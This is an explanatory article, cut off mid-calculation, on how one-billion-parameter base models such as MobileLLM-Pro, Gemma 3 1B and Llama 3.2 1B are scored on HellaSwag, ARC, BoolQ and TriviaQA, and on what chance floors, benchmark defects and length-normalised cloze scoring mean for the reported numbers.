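# How small language models are compared on shared pre-training benchmarks, and what the reported numbers can and cannot show

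## Base models, benchmarks and the table used as an example

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters, and the full set a model can handle is its vocabulary. To generate text, one picks the most probable token, or randomly picks from the more probable ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide from a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes every test of a language model as using either these probabilities or the generated text.

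Pre-training is the long first stage of building such a model. The developers start with random internal numbers, run an enormous amount of text through the model, and adjust the numbers step by step so that the model's probabilities fit the text better. Huber, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report*, used 1.4 trillion tokens in the main phase of pre-training a small model that Meta built for phones. Just under 90% of the mixture came from a collection of educational web pages, and the rest was mostly code, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer forums. They also used distillation, which trains the model to match the full set of next-token probabilities given by a much larger model (here Meta's Llama 4 Scout), instead of the one token that actually came next, as in ordinary pre-training.

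Pre-training produces a base model, a language model that is good at continuing documents but has not yet been tuned to follow instructions or chat.

The "1B" in a model's name means it has roughly one billion of those internal numbers, called parameters. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists 698 million ordinary parameters for Gemma 3 1B, plus 302 million in the embedding, the table that assigns each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. MobileLLM-Pro has 1,084 million parameters in total, and would have about 260 million more if it used separate embedding tables for input and output. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, lists Llama 3.2 1B at 1.2 billion and OLMo 2 1B at 1.5 billion, so one "1B" model can be 50% larger than another.

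Developers care about this size class mainly because its models need little memory. MobileLLM-Pro takes 2.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 590 megabytes after its developers compress it to 4 bits, which a phone can hold. The size label doesn't show how much text a model was trained on, and that amount varies more than model size does. Gemma 3 1B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and, according to Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B was trained on 9 trillion.

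### How a base model takes a test

A base model given the line "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", since a document that contains one quiz question often contains another. That continuation is plausible but doesn't answer the question, so whoever runs the test has to write the question up as a document whose natural continuation is the answer.

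The usual method is a few-shot prompt, which shows some solved examples before the real question. Lambert's *Lecture 12*, from a course on the later stages of training, includes a complete one. It opens with a line announcing sample questions and answers, followed by two solved questions, one about the hypotenuse of a right triangle and one about the chemical symbol for sodium. Each has four lettered options and the correct letter filled in. The prompt then gives a calculus question with four options and ends just after the words "Correct Answer:", so a model that continues the pattern has to produce a letter.

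This is a 2-shot prompt because it contains two examples. A k-shot prompt contains k examples, and a 0-shot prompt contains none. Lambert says prompts normally include three to eight examples or more, with five for MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects) and eight for GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems). The examples don't change the model's parameters. They are meant to establish the format, but they can also provide hints about the task.

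A benchmark is a fixed public set of questions with known answers, used to score models. Because the set is fixed, two laboratories can test two models on the same questions a year apart. According to Open Evals, a top score means that a model is the best on these samples of a specific task, which people hope is a good proxy for some wider ability, "without any guarantee".

An evaluation harness is the software that turns a benchmark's questions into prompts, runs the model and computes the score. The best known is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, from the research group EleutherAI. Others include LightEval from Hugging Face and OLMES from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The benchmark fixes the questions, but the way they are posed can usually vary a good deal between harnesses. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) draws on the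 lm-eval developers' three years of experience with evaluation. The persistent problems it lists include models' sensitivity to the evaluation setup and the difficulty of comparing methods properly.

A baseline is a rival model whose scores are compared with those of the new one. Laboratories differ on how to get those scores and whether to publish them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) compares Open-1B with OLMo 2 1B, whose developers had not published scores for five of the ten tasks in one average. The Open-1B developers therefore downloaded OLMo 2 1B and ran it in the same frozen version of the harness. Where their method matched the original one, the scores agreed, and the MMLU scores were identical at 26.9. The Gemma Team left other companies' models out of its table of standard benchmark results for instruction-tuned models. It explained that the developers of those models often use their own evaluation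 settings, and that running the models under Google's settings would not guarantee a fair comparison. It referred readers to third-party leaderboards instead.

### The MobileLLM-Pro table

Meta released MobileLLM-Pro in October 2025 and the technical report followed in November. Huber and colleagues chose two baselines, Google's Gemma 3 1B and Meta's own earlier Llama 3.2 1B. Their main table for the base models has eleven rows, and all scores are percentages:

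| Benchmark | Metric | MobileLLM-Pro | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | acc_char | 67.11 | 62.30 | 65.69 |
| BoolQ | acc_char | 76.24 | 63.20 | 62.51 |
| PIQA | acc_char | 76.55 | 73.80 | 75.14 |
| SIQA | acc_char | 50.87 | 48.90 | 45.60 |
| TriviaQA | em | 39.85 | 39.80 | 23.81 |
| Natural Questions | em | 15.76 | 9.48 | 5.48 |
| ARC-Challenge | acc_char | 52.62 | 38.40 | 38.28 |
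| ARC-Easy | acc_char | 76.28 | 73.00 | 63.47 |
| WinoGrande | acc_char | 62.83 | 58.20 | 61.09 |
| OBQA | acc_char | 43.60 | — | 37.20 |
| NIH | em | 100.00 | — | 96.80 |

The dashes mean "Not published". The label "acc_char" means accuracy on multiple-choice questions, adjusted for the length of each answer in characters, and "em" means exact match, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

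Most of the benchmarks fall into a few types. HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande test everyday common sense. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual knowledge, BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, and the two ARC rows and OBQA (OpenBookQA) test elementary science. NIH (needle in a haystack) instead tests how well the model handles length, by asking it to retrieve one planted item from a very long text.

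Huber and colleagues conclude that their model, MobileLLM-Pro, beats both baselines on every metric and on the average. They highlight gains of more than 5 points over both baselines on BoolQ, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge. They acknowledge that the gain over Gemma on TriviaQA is minor, but still count it towards a new state of the art (the best result reported so far). They call MobileLLM-Pro the most capable generalist language model in the 1B class.

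The size of the average lead appears in Meta's *MobileLLM-P1 Model Card*, the page that accompanies the download: 5.7% over Gemma 3 1B and 7.9% over Llama 3.2 1B. Both figures can be recovered from the table as differences in percentage points, but only by averaging over different rows. The 5.7 is the mean lead over the nine rows where Gemma has a score. The 7.9 is the mean over all eleven, including the NIH row, which the card itself leaves blank for both rivals. On the nine rows that all three models share, the lead over Llama comes to 8.6. (Another table in the technical report gives 61.81 as MobileLLM-Pro's own average over the same eleven scores, whose plain mean is 60.16.)

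In the main table, MobileLLM-Pro leads Gemma 3 1B by 0.05 points on TriviaQA, or one question in two thousand, and by 13 points on BoolQ. The table has no Gemma score for OBQA or NIH, so on those benchmarks MobileLLM-Pro can be compared only with Llama 3.2 1B.

### What people want such a table to tell them

Huber and colleagues conclude from these results that their model outperforms the other two, that their pre-training strategies and data curation are effective, and that the model is the most capable generalist of its size. Readers likewise use release tables to judge which released model is better, which training recipe is better, and whether the model will be useful, but one set of numbers cannot be equally good evidence for all three.

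The most modest comparison is between released models, which are finished files of parameters that anyone can download, regardless of how they were made. A model may still be the better one even if its developer used four times as much text or had a lucky training run. Showing that it is better requires giving each model the same questions in the same way, and enough of them that the gap is unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues later produced this kind of evidence by re-testing MobileLLM-Pro and both of its rivals under one setup.

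A claim that one recipe is better than another requires a much more controlled comparison. MobileLLM-Pro and Gemma 3 1B differ in training text, teacher models, vocabulary and architecture. Google also wanted the Gemma 3 family to cover many languages, while Meta's model is for English only. Any of these differences could widen or narrow a gap in their scores. The standard way to isolate the effect of one ingredient is an ablation, in which developers train a model with only that ingredient changed and compare results on the same benchmarks.

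Huber and colleagues also ran ablations, which are arguably more informative about the recipe than the whole Gemma column. With the budget fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, a uniform mixture of data sources gave an average score of 38.70, and their own weighted mixture gave 49.31. Replacing ordinary pre-training with distillation raised the score to 53.74, even though they cut the number of training steps to offset the computation used by the larger model. Before generalising from these gains, one would still want to know how much the scores vary when the same recipe is run with a different random seed.

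People who design training recipes also want evidence early in training. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, which describes a 2025 competition on early-training evaluation, argues that choices made during the first few hundred billion tokens have an outsized effect on the final model, and that most scientific benchmarks fail to separate good choices from bad ones in that period. It contrasts these benchmarks with common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. This probably helps explain why tests from 2018 and 2019 are still common in tables of small models. Open Evals considers the older reasoning and common-sense sets too easy, and too likely to have leaked into training data, for anything except ablations and evaluating pre-training.

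Usefulness is the quality the table measures least directly, because hardly anyone will use the base model as it stands. People will use a tuned version, often compressed, for tasks such as shortening a message or looking something up, and direct evidence of usefulness comes from a trial on such tasks. Huber and colleagues ran a small trial with the instruction-tuned versions. They gave each pair of models 100 prompts per task, and one human rater per prompt chose the better response or called a tie. For tool calling, where the model has to issue a correctly formed command to another program, a larger language model judged the responses.

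MobileLLM-Pro beat Llama 3.2 1B on all four tasks. Against Gemma 3 1B, it won recall by 47 to 30 and tool calling by 53 to 24, but lost summarization by 47 to 51 and rewriting by 45 to 49. The authors read the trial as support for their benchmark results, which seems fair for recall and tool calling. The two losses are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that Gemma is the better summarizer. But Gemma's base version trails MobileLLM-Pro's on all nine rows where it has a score, and someone who saw only those rows would hardly have predicted a near tie on two of the four tasks.

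## What HellaSwag, BoolQ, TriviaQA and ARC contain

Before comparing two scores, it helps to know the "floor", which is the best score a model can get while ignoring the question. Random guessing gets about 25% on questions with four options and 50% on questions with two. If one of the two answers is more common, always giving that answer scores above 50% (this is the majority-class score). When a model has to write out the answer itself, the floor is practically zero.

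Dataset makers usually divide their questions into training, validation and test splits. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, lists the split and size used for each of the eight multiple-choice benchmarks in Meta's table. The three columns on the right show how many points above the floor each model scored in Meta's table.

| Benchmark | Split | Questions | Options | Floor (%) | MobileLLM-Pro | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
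|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | validation | 10,042 | 4 | 25.0 | 42.1 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| ARC-Easy | test | 2,376 | 4 | 25.0 | 51.3 | 48.0 | 38.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | test | 1,172 | 4 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| BoolQ | validation | 3,270 | 2 | 62.2 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | validation | 1,838 | 2 | 50.0 | 26.6 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| SIQA | validation | 1,954 | 3 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
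| WinoGrande | validation | 1,267 | 2 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| OBQA | test | 500 | 4 | 25.0 | 18.6 | — | 12.2 |

A few ARC questions have three or five options. The sizes are for the full splits, but a harness may use fewer questions. Gu and colleagues use a random 1,000 questions from most of the larger sets. They argue that differences in prompt formatting usually matter more than the precision gained from using more questions.

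PIQA items give a practical goal and two proposed ways to reach it. Social IQa (SIQA) items describe an everyday situation and test whether the model can work out people's motives or reactions. In WinoGrande, the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two candidates. OBQA questions draw on a small "book" of science facts, which evaluators usually don't show the model.

### HellaSwag

In HellaSwag, the model gets the beginning of a description and has to pick the most likely of four endings. One item, labeled "Shaving", begins with a bearded man speaking to a camera and making faces. In the right ending, he "holds up a razor and begins shaving his face". In one of the wrong endings, he is "seen eating food on a ladder while still speaking".

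Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built HellaSwag because BERT, a 2018 Google model, had scored over 86% on its predecessor, SWAG, soon after SWAG's release. Earlier models had scored below 60%. To find out how BERT did so well, they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the beginning of each description. Its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. SWAG's right endings came from people and its wrong ones from a language model, and BERT had mostly learned to tell them apart by their style.

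HellaSwag was an attempt to close that shortcut. The contexts are captions of online videos, from a collection called ActivityNet, and passages from the how-to site WikiHow. The right ending is the text that actually came next. OpenAI's first GPT, also from 2018, wrote the wrong ones, and the researchers then selected among them by a procedure they call adversarial filtering:

1. They randomly divided the items into a larger and a smaller part, and trained BERT-Large on the larger part to recognise the real ending.
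2. In the smaller part, they replaced the wrong endings that BERT could easily reject with other endings from GPT.
3. They repeated this with new random divisions until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.

Crowd workers then looked at six endings per context, and the researchers replaced any machine-written ending that the workers found realistic. They kept the 70,000 contexts on which workers agreed most. People scored 95.6% on the finished test, compared with 47.3% for BERT-Large, even after it was trained on HellaSwag examples.

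The filtering made the wrong endings hard for BERT in particular, and a newer model doesn't make all the same mistakes. The wrong endings were also generated by a 2018 language model, so a better model should assign them lower probability than human writing. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that reaching human-level scores would take more than 100,000 years of computing on one graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Both improved, and by 2025 a 32-billion-parameter model could score 92%.

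The answers to HellaSwag's test split are not public, so nearly everyone reports scores on the validation split. Of the validation split's 10,042 items, 3,243 come from video captions and 6,799 from WikiHow.

### HellaSwag with the context removed

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, ran an endings-only test on HellaSwag. They deleted the activity label and the context, keeping only the endings and, for most video items, the first words of the sentence that the ending completes. Without training the models on the task, they counted the ending to which each model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The models included Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

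| Model | With context | Endings only | Same choice both times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 44% | 70% |

Chance is 25%, so both models get well over half of their above-chance score without seeing what the ending is supposed to follow. The context adds about 15 points for each. Llama's lead over Gemma is 3 points with the context and 3 points without it, which suggests that Llama isn't ahead because it makes better use of the context. (In Meta's table Llama leads Gemma by 3.4.)

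Chizhov and colleagues put more weight on the last column. Averaged over all their models, 68% of choices stayed the same, and the result was similar when they replaced the context with "Lorem ipsum" filler text. They conclude that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure common-sense reasoning and that people should stop using it in its current state. The agreement figure seems weaker evidence than the accuracies, because a model that used the context perfectly would still make the same choice whenever the right ending was also the most natural sentence. But the 47% accuracy from the endings alone is hard to dismiss. Leaked test questions are probably not the main reason for it, since Llama picked the same *wrong* ending with and without the context on 26% of the items. All ten models they tested also got the same 18% of the questions right without the context, which would almost never happen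 if they were guessing at random.

They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, look for defects in all 10,042 items:

| Defect | Share of items |
|---|---:|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% |
| Grammar errors in at least one wrong ending | 39.4% |
| Nonsense in at least one wrong ending | 84.5% |
| Another ending as good as the right one | 21.1% |
| Ending marked as right is not the best | 3.7% |

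Claude found grammar problems in the contexts of 95.7% of the video items, against 12.9% of the WikiHow items. Some of the flagged video contexts may only be captions that break off mid-sentence, as the format requires. An item can also have two endings that fit. In one about a man sitting on a roof, one ending has him "ripping level tiles off" and another has him start "pulling up roofing on a roof", but only one is marked correct.

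How far can one trust a model's labels? In a later version of the paper, under the title *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov and colleagues used labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had two people check 100 of the items. On whether the context had grammar errors or typos, Gemini agreed with the two people on 76% and 80% of the items, and they agreed with each other on 78%. On which other endings fit equally well, there was next to no agreement: an overlap of 3% between Gemini and either person, and 7% between the two people. The grammar counts therefore look roughly right, while the 21% for equally good endings deserves little weight. (An earlier check of 300 items by Edwin Chen put the share with errors of any kind at 36%.)

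These defects affect scores. Llama 3.2 1B scores 52% on items where the right ending contains a grammar error and 65% on items where a wrong ending does. Gemma 3 1B scores 49% and 62% on the same items. The gap is 13 points for both, so the defects don't seem to favour either model, but they make a HellaSwag score harder to interpret. Ending length also matters. Llama scores 72% when the right ending is the longest of the four and 59% when a wrong one is, although the size of this effect depends on how the harness adjusts for length.

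Chizhov and colleagues made a smaller, 1,525-question test called GoldenSwag from the items that passed all their checks. The large models score higher on it than on HellaSwag, and the small ones score lower. Given only the endings, the small models score below chance, partly because the researchers had removed every question that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the context.

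*HellaSwag-Pro*, by Li, Li and colleagues, tests whether models understand common-sense knowledge or have memorised patterns of expression. It keeps the knowledge the same and varies the question, using seven types of variant and 11,200 cases in two languages.

A higher HellaSwag score is reasonable evidence that one model is better than another at predicting ordinary English prose, which is the goal of pre-training, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has more common sense.

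### ARC

ARC stands for AI2 Reasoning Challenge. For *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions that examiners had written for schoolchildren aged about 8 to 13. The researchers worried that simple tricks could solve many of the questions, so they sorted them with two simple programs, each drawing on 50 billion tokens of web text.

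The retrieval program joined the question to each option in turn, searched the web text for the result, and picked the option with the best-matching sentence. The co-occurrence program measured how strongly the words of the question and the words of each option go together. For two phrases *x* and *y* it computed

log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where p(x, y) is the probability of finding both within ten words of each other, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. It averaged this over all pairs of phrases and picked the option with the highest average.

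The Challenge set contains the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong, and the Easy set contains the other 5,197. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is an Easy question, because many web pages state that a barometer measures air pressure. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is a Challenge question. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

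"Challenge" therefore means that two particular programs both failed to answer the question correctly. This selection favours questions where the option most strongly associated with the question is wrong. A small language model that relies on such associations will tend to choose the same wrong options, which may partly explain why Gemma 3 1B falls from 73.0 on ARC-Easy to 38.4 on ARC-Challenge, and Llama 3.2 1B from 63.5 to 38.3.

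The old programs can serve as a baseline for ARC, but only on the Easy and Challenge sets combined, because each program's mistakes helped decide which questions went into each set. The co-occurrence program scores 77.8% on the Easy test questions, which is higher than MobileLLM-Pro, and 2.0% on the Challenge questions. Pooling the two test splits removes the effect of the sorting. Over all 3,548 questions, the co-occurrence program gets about 53%, Llama 3.2 1B about 55%, Gemma 3 1B about 62% and MobileLLM-Pro about 68%. Although the program could search its web text during the test and would be useless for almost anything else, an ARC average in the mid-fifties doesn't require much reasoning.

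Random guessing scores 25.02% on both ARC test splits, rather than 25%, because a few questions don't have exactly four options. Meta may have left some of these questions out. Its table gives ARC-Challenge scores of 52.62 for MobileLLM-Pro and 38.28 for Llama. Neither score matches a whole number of correct answers out of the 1,172 questions in the full test set, but both would match one out of 1,165.

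### BoolQ and the score for always answering "yes"

BoolQ's questions come from real Google searches. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) picked searches that began with words such as "did", "is" or "can", and kept those for which Google returned a Wikipedia page in the first five results. An annotator then decided whether the question was clear, looked for a passage on that page that answered it, and marked the answer as yes or no. In the test, the model gets both the question and the passage.

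One BoolQ question is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" According to the passage, the Sharks reached the finals once and lost to Pittsburgh. The passage doesn't state outright that they haven't won, so the model has to infer the answer "no". BoolQ questions often require this kind of inference. Clark and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the questions could be answered by spotting a paraphrase in the passage.

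People who search for a yes/no answer more often turn out to be asking about something true. "Yes" is the right answer to 62.17% of the validation questions, or 2,033 of 3,270. A program that prints "yes" every time, without reading anything, therefore scores 62.17%. Here is the BoolQ row from Meta's table beside that number:

| | Score | Correct answers (approx.) | More than "always yes" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
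| Always "yes" | 62.17 | 2,033 | — |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.51 | 2,044 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.20 | 2,067 | 34 |
| MobileLLM-Pro | 76.24 | 2,493 | 460 |

Two of the three models in the row score about as well as a program that ignores the input, and only MobileLLM-Pro scores clearly higher. Without that floor for comparison, the row would seem to show two decent models and a better one.

This doesn't prove that Gemma and Llama answer "yes" every time. If a model answers "yes" to a share *q* of the questions, regardless of the correct answer, its expected score is 0.62*q* + 0.38(1 − *q*), which is 62% if it always answers "yes" and 50% if it does so half the time. A model that gives a mixture of answers and still scores 62% must be using some information from the text. Reporting accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" questions would distinguish the two cases. A model that always answers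 "yes" gets 100% and 0%, which average 50%, while a model that gets 62% of each kind right averages 62%. Meta's table, like most release tables, doesn't give this breakdown.

In the original BoolQ experiments, none of the pre-trained models that Clark and colleagues tried beat the majority-class score without training on BoolQ's own examples. After that training, BERT-Large scored 64.5% from the question alone, 66.7% from the passage alone and 76.9% from both. For BERT, then, clues in just the question or just the passage add at most a few points over the majority-class score. A model that scores 76%, as MobileLLM-Pro does, is almost certainly using the question and the passage together.

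Gemma and Llama may be unable to work out the answer, or they may work it out but fail to express it in the test's format, by assigning a higher probability to the word "yes" or "no". For Gemma, the format seems at least as likely to be the problem. Its instruction-tuned version nearly tied with MobileLLM-Pro's in Meta's summarization trial, which would be odd if the model couldn't understand a paragraph, though the tuning may have helped. Including question-and-answer text in pre-training could plausibly teach a model the format without greatly improving its reading comprehension.

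A model's BoolQ score jumps once it has learned to do the task at all, so the 13-point gap between MobileLLM-Pro and Gemma mostly reflects that MobileLLM-Pro has learned the task and Gemma hasn't. BoolQ accounts for a quarter of the total lead over Gemma that Huber and colleagues report. Without it, the average lead falls from 5.7 points to 4.7.

BoolQ also has a ceiling somewhat below 100%. Three of the researchers answered 110 questions again and settled their disagreements by discussion. The original annotations matched their answers on 90% of the questions. Of the eleven mismatches, six were debatable and five were mistakes in the original annotations.

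### TriviaQA and Natural Questions

In TriviaQA, a model has to produce the answer itself instead of choosing from options. The questions and answers come from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017). An easy example is "What is solid CO2 commonly called?", with the answer "dry ice". A harder one describes a Second World War campaign in the Aegean, and the answer is the 1961 film it inspired, *The Guns of Navarone*.

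Joshi and colleagues intended TriviaQA as a test of reading. For each question they gathered web pages and Wikipedia articles that contained the answer, about six on average, and a system had to find the answer in them. People who test base models usually leave the documents out and give the model only the question, after a few solved examples. The questions then test how many facts the model has kept from its training text. The set has more than 40,000 different answers, so blind guessing scores close to zero and the scores need no correction for chance.

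"TriviaQA" can refer to several sets of questions. These are the sizes of the evaluation splits:

| Source of the documents | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 7,993 | 7,701 |
| Web | 9,951 | 9,509 |
| Wikipedia, checked by a person | 297 | 584 |
| Web, checked by a person | 322 | 733 |

The Web questions, including those for training, total 95,956, the size of the whole dataset, so the Wikipedia questions must overlap with them. Adding the two validation splits together gives 17,944 entries but counts many questions twice. An unfiltered version has 110,495 questions, including those for which the researchers found no document containing the answer. Meta's table labels its row only "TriviaQA", without specifying the version or split. MobileLLM-Pro's lead of 0.05 points over Gemma would be four questions on the Wikipedia validation split and five on the Web one.

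TriviaQA answers are scored by exact match. If the answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, any alternative name Wikipedia records for that article also counts, because a person or place can have many names. In a sample of 200 answers, 93% were such titles. For numbers and free phrases, only the one given answer counts.

The aliases help, but they don't cover every valid answer. Joshi and colleagues checked 100 wrong answers from a reading system that scored about 40%. In three cases the answer key was wrong, in three more the system's answer was valid but missing from the key, and twelve answers were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". If that sample is typical, errors and omissions like the first six lowered the system's score by between three and four points. A base model that answers from memory will make different mistakes, but it is scored against the same key.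 A model that tends to phrase answers as the key does could therefore score slightly higher without knowing more.

Natural Questions, the other recall test in Meta's table, pairs real Google searches with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. BoolQ reuses this procedure and takes about 3,000 of its questions from Natural Questions.

### Why developers use these tests at one billion parameters

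A benchmark can rank small models only if they score above chance. Chizhov and colleagues tested eight models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on HellaSwag, and their scores ranged from 41% to 69%, far above chance but with plenty of room for improvement. Gu and colleagues give a similar reason for building their standard around multiple choice. They say that tasks where the model has to generate its answer, such as mathematics and coding, tend to be less informative early in training and for small base models.

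Multiple choice alone isn't enough, however, because the way of asking matters a great deal for models this small. Gu and colleagues use an ARC-Easy question about what Earth's core is mainly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. One method lists the options with letters and checks whether the model gives "B" the highest probability. Another omits the list, puts each answer after the question in turn, and checks whether the model gives "iron" a higher probability than the other answers. The second method is close to what the model did throughout pre-training. The first also requires the model to connect the right answer to an arbitrary label earlier in the prompt, which small base models often can't do yet.

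This is why MMLU, which models are normally asked to answer with a letter, is of little use for ranking models of this size. OLMo 2 1B scores 26.9%, less than two points above the 25% expected from guessing. It may still know a good deal about the subjects in MMLU but be unable to express that knowledge as a letter. For the same reason, two models that score 26% and 27% may differ a lot in what they know.

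Comparing answer texts has its own drawbacks. It can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", which only makes sense beside the others. It also gives a model credit for rating the right answer as more likely text than the other options, whether or not the question affected that rating. This helps small models score above chance on HellaSwag early in training, but it also lets Llama 3.2 1B score 47% there without seeing the context.

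## How a model's output becomes a score

Evaluators can score a model on a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities it assigns either to the answer texts (the cloze formulation) or to the option letters (the multiple-choice formulation).

The examples in the next few pages use an invented question in the style of ARC, "What is Earth's core mostly made of?", with the options (A) iron, (B) rock with some water and (C) rock with some ice. The probabilities used to score it are also invented.

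### The question in cloze form

The harness writes a prompt that ends with the question and, on a new line, the word "Answer:". It then takes these steps:

1. It adds option A to the end of the prompt, as though someone had already answered.
2. It runs the model on the whole text and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the option, given everything before that token.
3. It multiplies these probabilities, which gives the probability of the whole option.
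4. It goes back to the bare prompt and does the same with option B, then with option C.
5. It counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

The model never sees the options side by side, and it doesn't write anything. In practice the harness adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to handle accurately. For a prompt *q* and an answer *a* made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, it computes

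ln P(a | q) = ln P(t₁ | q) + ln P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

These logarithms are never above zero, and the most probable answer has the one closest to zero. Suppose the four tokens of option B, "rock with some water", get −3.5, −2.3, −0.9 and −1.3, for a total of −8.0. Option C starts with the same three tokens, which get the same values, so if its last token, "ice", gets −1.1, its total is −7.8. "Iron" is a single token with −3.0, a probability of about 5%.

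### Four ways to rank the answers

Every extra token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number below one, so long answers start at a disadvantage. Evaluators use four rules, three of which try to correct for this or for how common the answer's words are:

- Raw: ln P(a | q)
- Per token: ln P(a | q) ÷ number of tokens in *a*
- Per character: ln P(a | q) ÷ number of characters in *a*
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI): ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | "Answer:")

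The last term in the PMI formula is the log-probability of the same answer when the prompt contains only the word "Answer:". The character count depends on whether the space before the answer is included. By default, lm-eval inserts that space, as EleutherAI's *Your First Task* explains, and Gu and colleagues count it as part of the answer. The example does the same, so "iron" has five characters.

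| | A: iron | B: rock with some water | C: rock with some ice | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|:---:|
| Characters | 5 | 21 | 19 | |
| Tokens | 1 | 4 | 4 | |
| Log-probability after the question | −3.0 | −8.0 | −7.8 | |
| Log-probability after "Answer:" alone | −7.5 | −11.0 | −10.5 | |
| Raw score | −3.0 | −8.0 | −7.8 | A |
| Per-token score | −3.00 | −2.00 | −1.95 | C |
| Per-character score | −0.600 | −0.381 | −0.411 | B |
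| PMI score | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | A |

With the same model probabilities, the raw rule and PMI select the correct option, while the other two rules each select a different one of the two wrong options.

Both length rules favour the long answers here because the later words of a phrase are often easy to predict. After "rock with", the word "some" adds only 0.9, which improves the average for the whole phrase. "Iron" has no easy words to offset its first one. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length also frequently over-corrects on real benchmarks, creating a bias towards longer answers. He proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which starts from an explicit assumption about how likely each answer length is and uses it to compute the probability of each option. This method requires no extra runs of the model and showed less length bias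 than either the raw or the length-normalised score across benchmarks and few-shot settings.

PMI instead measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. In the example, "iron" is about 90 times as probable after the question as after the word "Answer:" alone, while "rock with some water" is only about 20 times as probable. This helps when the right answer is a phrase the model would rarely write, but the harness has to run the model a second time on each answer, without the question.

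The per-token rule can pick different answers for two models that assign the same probabilities, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model gives all three answers the same probabilities as before, but its vocabulary splits "iron" into two tokens. The per-token score for "iron" rises from −3.0 to −1.5, and A wins instead of C. According to EleutherAI's blog post *Multiple Choice Normalization*, lm-eval doesn't report a per-token score because of this dependence on the vocabulary.

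Gu and colleagues consider EleutherAI's objection irrelevant because a rule only has to rank the options for one model at a time, and that model's vocabulary is fixed. But the ranking determines the accuracy, and people compare accuracies across models, so the objection seems right in principle. It may not matter much in practice for English. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the average per-token and per-character scores never differed by more than 2.3 points on any task. Hugging Face later added the per-token rule to LightEval in the code change *Probability Metric + New Normalization*, after finding that it worked better than per-character scoring for most languages other than English.

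### What acc, acc_norm and acc_char mean

Release tables usually identify the rule by a short label, if at all. EleutherAI's *Metrics*, the documentation of lm-eval's scoring code, defines the labels that readers are most likely to meet:

| Rule | Label in lm-eval | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | acc | Reported for all multiple-choice tasks |
| Per token | — | GPT-3, on most tasks |
| Per character | acc_norm | Llama models, on most tasks |
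| PMI | acc_mutual_info | GPT-3, on ARC and OBQA |

Researchers introduced the cloze formulation for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They used PMI on only a few tasks, and according to EleutherAI's blog post, their only justification was that it improved performance on those tasks.

The meaning of acc_norm has shifted slightly. The blog post defines it using log-probability per byte, while the current documentation uses log-probability per character and calls the per-byte version acc_bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the two scores nearly always agree on English benchmarks. They can differ in languages such as Russian, where each letter takes two bytes and a space takes one.

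Meta's label, acc_char, is not a built-in lm-eval metric. Going by its name, it is the same quantity as acc_norm. The label also indicates that Meta ran these tests in cloze form, because dividing by length would be pointless if every answer were a single letter.

According to EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics*, lm-eval calculates both acc and acc_norm by default for most multiple-choice tasks. Whoever writes the release table can therefore report either score, and if the table gives only "accuracy", readers can't tell from it which one was used.

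### Why the longer word can win on BoolQ

BoolQ's two answers, "yes" and "no", are normally single tokens. Length normalisation isn't needed, but a harness that applies the same rule to every task will divide by length anyway. With the space, "yes" has four characters and "no" has three. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.46 and "no" a probability of 0.54:

- yes: ln 0.46 ÷ 4 = −0.777 ÷ 4 = −0.194
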